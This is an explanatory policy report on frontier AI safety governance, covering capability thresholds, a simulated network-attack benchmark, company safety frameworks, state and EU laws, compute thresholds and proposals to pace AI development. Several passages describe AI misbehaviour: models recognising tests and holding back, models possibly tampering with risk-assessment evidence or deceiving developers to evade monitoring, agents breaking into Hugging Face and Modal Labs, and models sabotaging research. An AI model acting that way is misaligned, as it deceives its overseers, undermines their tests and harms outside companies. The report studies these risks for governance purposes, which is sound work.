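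Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They find that for a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that full public access would add around $67 billion a year, or about $13 billion even at the low end of the cybercrime range. But they acknowledge that most of the other inputs are their own guesses. The $1 billion limit is also a loose comparison, because it comes from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total.

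Their proposed minimum sensibly does not depend on these sums. A model reaches the lowest level if it completes, even once, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). No model had done this before 2026.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (with a tenth of the budget) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
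| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result. With the type of interval they specify, however, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement adds nothing. Bad luck is a bigger problem, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, and would then look as safe as one that can't do the task at all.

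Frontier models had already passed this lowest level when it was proposed in July 2026. The proposal also includes higher levels for models that independently find software vulnerabilities and for models that independently break into well-defended targets. Automated systems have reached the first of these higher levels for open-source software, in which one system found 203 previously unknown flaws.

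The same method produces no number for biological weapons because there is too little evidence, so Anterola and colleagues can only list what is missing. This gap is a concern because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

Automated AI research needs a different approach because an AI that speeds up AI research could make many other dangers arrive sooner, rather than causing one particular kind of harm. Anterola and colleagues propose choosing a measure of AI progress, estimating its normal trend, and checking whether new models depart from it. They think this would cover what all three companies' frameworks say about automated research.

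Outside evaluators could run the cyber test today. Checking whether restricted access keeps criminals out would require data that only the company has, and no public body can yet demand that data to enforce a common minimum standard.

### Why a safe result may be wrong

A test can only find the abilities that testers bring out of a model. On the simulated network attack, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails within the official limit might therefore succeed for a criminal who allowed it more tokens. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had mistakenly left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low.

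Testers may also overlook whole categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for risks nobody had identified before. A framework that covers biology, cyber attacks and automated research could miss a danger outside those areas.

Evaluation awareness, the ability of models to recognise tests, is harder to fix. A model can behave differently in a test without planning to deceive. Training may have taught it that caution earns a reward in situations that look like tests.

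A model that completes the network attack is clearly capable of it, but a model that fails may have held back because it recognised the test. Since frameworks usually require more safeguards only after a test shows a dangerous capability, evaluation awareness makes them too lenient much more often than too strict.

The risk that a model will recognise a test is more serious when researchers are testing how it chooses to behave. They give the model an opportunity to deceive or sabotage and see whether it does, but good behaviour is weak evidence if the model can tell the test from real work. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it can't offer guarantees about a technology "that may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, its readers must consider whether those systems have tampered with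 the evidence.

One response is to rely on more than test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments it can contain: the model lacks the dangerous ability, it is unlikely to try anything harmful, or safeguards would stop it if it did. Evaluation awareness directly undermines the first two. The argument from safeguards is less vulnerable because it can assume that the model is both capable and hostile, but someone still has to test the safeguards against an attacker making a full effort.

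### How firm the promises are

Experts broadly agree that AI companies should not set danger thresholds alone. Schuett and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 379 experts to rate statements about thresholds in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the most support, at 1.56. The statement that AI companies alone should set them had the least, at −1.43. Having governments alone set them was also unpopular, at −0.42.

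The experts disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by training compute, and nearly as much about whether a capability threshold should decide if development pauses. People from the private sector were also less keen on outside scrutiny, giving 0.5 to the proposal that a company should tell an independent public body when it passes a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues warn that it may have implied they were.

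Existing frameworks give outsiders little to verify. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders can't judge whether a company's thresholds are set at the right level if it hasn't said how much risk it accepts.

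The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less in practice. Inexperience explains only part of why the industry does badly against nuclear power, because a company that copied its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies did not firmly commit to important steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

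In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) checked whether each clause of OpenAI's framework allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They found that the framework requests tests for a few risks but demands none. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions.

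They also object that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to enable severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This objection is weaker, because any threshold permits whatever falls below it, and what matters is whether OpenAI set it at the right level. The finding about the chief executive is more serious, because it means the person with the strongest commercial reasons to release a model can overrule the people who assess its safety. That is hard to avoid in any voluntary policy, since the company that wrote it can also set it aside.

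### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic changed its policy in this way in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

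The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

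The argument has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much, and it may be better to say so beforehand. But every other developer can reason the same way, and the largest ones do. Google DeepMind writes that its measures will protect society only if others do as much, and OpenAI considers competitors' behaviour when it assesses risk. If each company waits for the others, none has to act first. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports rules that bind all developers, which the company also favours, more than it supports giving up its own promise before the problem had appeared.

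Anthropic still makes a narrower commitment. It applies if Anthropic both has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In April 2026, it also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

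### A threshold met on expectation

The threshold for automated research was the first real test of the new policy. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies them by 81.

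Anthropic was already struggling with this question in February 2026, when it said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from the same month and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

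METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

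The estimate is very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors go faster.

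With that much uncertainty, measurement alone can't settle whether a company has passed a threshold of exactly two. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a value of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

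On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was unsure of this.

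This is the kind of early trigger that Abaluck wants, except that the company made the forecast about itself. Counting expectations makes sense because by the time benchmarks reveal faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, outsiders can't check the forecast.

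The immediate consequences were modest. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep detailed logs of its AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on how its models behave. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already finished one planned item, a system for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards, in October, ahead of a January target. An outside expert must now review any risk report on models past the threshold if redactions would stop readers from judging it themselves.

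None of this automatically requires a pause. Anthropic expects to have models past the threshold, so its remaining commitment to delay might apply, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This voluntary step goes further than the plans listed in the policy. The pause keeps new models from the general public, but the threshold concerns what models do inside the company, where they could still speed up research. Anthropic had said in October that it might need a separate policy on the pace of research, and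 it plans to produce one by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

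## Laws that bind developers before release

A law is harder to change than a company's own safety framework and binds competitors too, so a careful company loses less ground by obeying it. Legislators can choose from several tools, from light to heavy. They can make a developer

- disclose how it manages risk and what its tests found
- report serious incidents
- manage risk to a standard set in law
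- let someone else test a model
- get permission before release, or withdraw a model when a regulator objects.

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports, while the European Union also requires developers to manage risk. In the United States, compulsory testing and powers to block a release are mostly still proposals. The federal government briefly forced two models offline in June 2026, but under export law.

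### California: publish a plan and keep to it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American law aimed at frontier developers. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have more duties.

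Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer's report must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and protection of model weights, and review it at least once a year.

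The law also covers models that are never released. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are valuable because a model can escape control or speed up research before its release.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law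 does not cover most American military use.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but it does not set how safe a model must be. A developer that breaks a commitment in its framework therefore breaks the law. This improves on voluntary policies, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, because a company can hardly break a promise to do what is "appropriate". A developer may even weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's policy change in February would meet that requirement.

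The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones that ignore their duties risk no fine under it. The law partly makes up for this by protecting employees who assess safety risks and report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

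### What counts as an incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines are reasonably short, but the definition is narrow. A developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the weights may have been circulating for months. The same condition applies to loss of control. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

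If the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage, that wording would have required OpenAI to report it only if its agents' conduct met the conditions on deception. A law meant to give early warning should probably cover such an event without an argument about definitions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed from California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

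The original bill for New York's RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. It also uses revenue instead of compute to decide which developers are large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

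New York sets a shorter deadline, requiring large developers to notify the state within 72 hours of identifying a qualifying incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can write detailed rules. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations. The rule-making power may matter more than the fines, because the office can revise its requirements as the technology changes without waiting for the legislature.

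Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that includes third-party audits (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Its disclosure duties begin the same day New York's law takes effect. An audit lets outsiders check whether a developer does what its framework promises, which they cannot do from a published framework or summary.

### The European Union: manage the risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a lower threshold and heavier duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk if their capabilities or impact are comparable.

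The developer of such a model must

1. evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
2. assess and reduce systemic risks
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. The code is voluntary, and following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

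Under the safety chapter, a developer defines levels of risk, decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must normally bring in independent evaluators. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

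The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. (A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which are a separate category.)

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission |
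| Duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The Californian fine is too small to deter a company that expects to gain from breaking the rules, though bad publicity and lawsuits might deter it.

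In the EU, a developer can release a model without prior approval, but the Commission can afterwards demand access to evaluate it and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Recall works for a model that runs on the company's own servers but is nearly useless for an open-weight model. This is the strongest reason for a check before release.

### Washington: voluntary tests and a sudden ban

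Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and federal policy rests largely on executive orders. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. It disclaims any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

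Under the order, security agencies build a classified benchmark for cyber abilities. If a model scores high enough, the government asks a participating developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is weak at hacking but helpful with pathogens would not qualify for this review.

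The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from developers, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take some time but seems worthwhile, since developers and the public have little reason to trust a secret test with a single judge.

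On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to compulsory powers and told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mills recounts that someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards, which could have exposed their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted all controls on 30 June.

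The episode lasted less than three weeks. It showed that the US government can stop a model under existing law, at least when it can cite foreign users. But export law has no published standard for how safe an AI model must be, and a developer could not have known in advance what would trigger the letter.

The administration has also tried to weaken state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI rules conflict with federal aims. The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one in May 2026. SB 53 still stands, because an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

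Overriding a law in this way is called preemption, and most of the serious bills in Congress offer it in exchange for national rules:

- A House draft of 4 June would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats.
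- The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- A Senate draft would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state laws. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Negotiators had published no text by mid-September, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports, and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

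The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns shutting down models that are already running.

Preempting state laws is reasonable if a strong national law replaces them, since filing three versions of the same report does not make a developer's work safer. It would be a mistake for Congress to suspend the state laws first and then fail to agree on a replacement.

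### The case for testing with a power to block

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues for the strictest of these tools, even though his company would be among the first they restricted. He thinks disclosure was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law would probably have missed the worst ones. He believes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have now made the cyber risks clear, and that biological risks may follow soon.

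He takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his example, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for risks involving cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and report incidents promptly.

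Critics can fairly object that such a law would suit Anthropic, because applying the same rule to every developer could protect the companies that are already ahead. Large companies already employ people to run these tests, and a new competitor would have to hire them. If testing cost $2 million per model, for example, testing one model would take 4% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 million and 0.004% of the revenue of one with sales of $50 billion.

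Exempting small developers, as SB 53 partly does, removes most of that burden. But it can also leave dangerous models untested, and a pathogen does as much harm whoever trained the model that helped make it. The California Legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The government could lower small developers' costs without exempting dangerous models by paying for the tests or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

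Current safety tests for AI models are weak. Aviation inspectors can load a wing until it breaks, but an AI model may pass its tests and still be dangerous, so an official certificate could give people more confidence than the evidence justifies. A failed test is still strong evidence of danger, and a regulator without the power to block a release could only publish the result. It therefore makes sense to treat a failure as a reason to stop and a pass as only one part of the argument for release.

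Pre-release reviews also keep defenders waiting for models that could help them find flaws. Anthropic released notable models in November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, so the 90-day review in the early draft of Trump's order would have lasted about as long as the gap between models. A 30-day limit is more tolerable, and early access for hospitals, banks and software maintainers would further reduce the harm from delay. Reviewers could also start work before training ends.

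Officials could also abuse a power to block releases by favouring a friendly company or punishing a critic. Amodei wants the power limited to his four risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The events of June support him. The government already has a crude power to block releases, so the choice is partly between using it by letter and using it under a statute with stated grounds and a right of appeal.

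The proposal's main gap is that its decisive check comes at deployment, which may be too late for the dangers of loss of control and automated research. To address these, a regulator would need to test models before the developer uses them extensively in-house.

### Why laws count operations

Each of these laws needs an easy way to determine which models it covers, and most use training compute. Developers can calculate compute before training starts, but they can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. Frontier-scale compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

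The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was close to the amount of computation used to train the largest models when legislators negotiated the Act. Researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26, which was meant to cover the next generation of models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California kept the 10^26 threshold.

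For the main stage of training, a standard approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes, and calculating how to adjust it takes about four more operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so only those count.

An outsider can estimate the total number of operations from the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10^25 operations.

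Such estimates can be badly wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, according to a forum user in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, had estimated that the initial training of some Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less than 10^26, though the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more.

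SB 53 may not count Claude Opus 4.6 as a frontier model, although the model completed half the steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. If it doesn't, a less careful developer of an equally capable model would have no duty under SB 53 to publish anything about it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway.

### A capable model below the line

As training methods improve, capable models will more often fall below legal compute thresholds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose a company trained a model in January 2026 with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. At that rate, a developer could match the model's ability in January 2027 with about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold.

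1. A year later, a competitor needs only a sixth as much compute for the same ability, or 5 × 10^25 operations.
2. It could train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13), or 4.2 × 10^25 operations.
3. Reinforcement learning adds another 0.8 × 10^25, which brings the total to 5 × 10^25.
4. The new model is just as capable as the old one, but at half of California's threshold it falls outside SB 53. At five times the EU's threshold, it still has to meet the AI Act's duties.

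The conclusion would hold even if methods improved only threefold, rather than the estimated sixfold, because the competitor would then need exactly 10^26 operations and SB 53 covers only models trained with more than that.

The way laws count compute can widen the gap. When the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training made up 90% to 99% of a model's total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*. Developers now also train models on text written by other models, or train a small model to imitate a large one. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model, but it does not clearly count the compute used to train the larger model that a small one imitates.

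Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover the model in this example, but also a growing number of ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore includes large models that are far behind the frontier and leaves out efficient ones that are at it.

Another option is a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. This would cover only around 15 models a year. But a model that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 would no longer be covered once someone trained a much larger one, even though the older model was no safer than before.

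### Other ways to draw the line

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing companies' voluntary limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after initial training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model, however little compute it took to train. A law could use the same measure.

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring safety problems of its own. He prefers to combine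 independent evaluators inside the companies with tests of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and the share of AI development that AI performs.

| Criterion | Can a developer know before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | With access to company records | Misses efficient models |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Misses a well-funded company with no sales |
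| Pretraining loss | It can forecast it | With access to the model and an agreed set of texts | Ignores later training |
| Capability tests | No | With access to the model | The model may do worse than it could |

No single criterion is both early and accurate, so a law works better if it uses one to decide who must run tests and another to decide which safeguards apply. A company's spending on AI development, or its total compute, would be a good basis for deciding who must test. Either would cover every new model from a leading developer, including the efficient ones, and leave small companies alone unless a test or an incident gave a reason to look at them. Test results could then determine the safeguards.

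California has a chance to make this change. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, taking into account how simple they are, whether developers can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify them. However, only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold.

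## Slowing or banning development

Most of the laws and bills described so far check models one at a time, and none of the laws in force limits how soon a stronger model may follow. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models, by company decision, law or treaty. In the summer of 2026, the idea gained support inside the companies that would have to slow down.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

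On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the same incident, the agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives also signed it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

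The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research. They wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not yet ask for one.

People who want a pause now and people who doubt that one will ever be needed could both sign the frontier lab employees' open letter, which calls for being able to pace AI. OpenAI was similarly conditional in its response, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that no real rule would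 deliver.

The companies have reasons to involve the government. A company that slows down alone loses ground, which is why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in February. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

### What a law could restrict

The AI Futures Project spent about a week turning the letter's request into possible rules. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, describes four options and calls them tentative.

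The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would order frontier companies to use all their computing power for inference, or running existing models, for outside customers. Inspectors would only need to check that every chip was either doing this or idle. The group thinks the US government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation. But a company could generate training data early and store it for later, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. A strict pause would also stop any in-house safety research that needs computing power, so the group sees it as a stopgap.

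The next option lets development continue slowly. A company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. For comparison, an illustrative company in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, uses 64% to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers.

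Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check how companies were using their chips. A company could try to evade the 70% rule by having a friendly customer generate training data with its model and then buying that data. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because much of it does both. If a company must publish the work, it has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, since it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company may keep its best code out of published experiments, which makes the safety research less relevant to its real models. The group would start at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share only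 if the work improved safety without making models too much more capable.

A third possibility is a nine-month lag, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. If a company finished a better model every three months, its researchers would be using one three generations behind the newest. The lag would slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims to its successor. People who doubt that AI speeds up research much have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would barely slow research.

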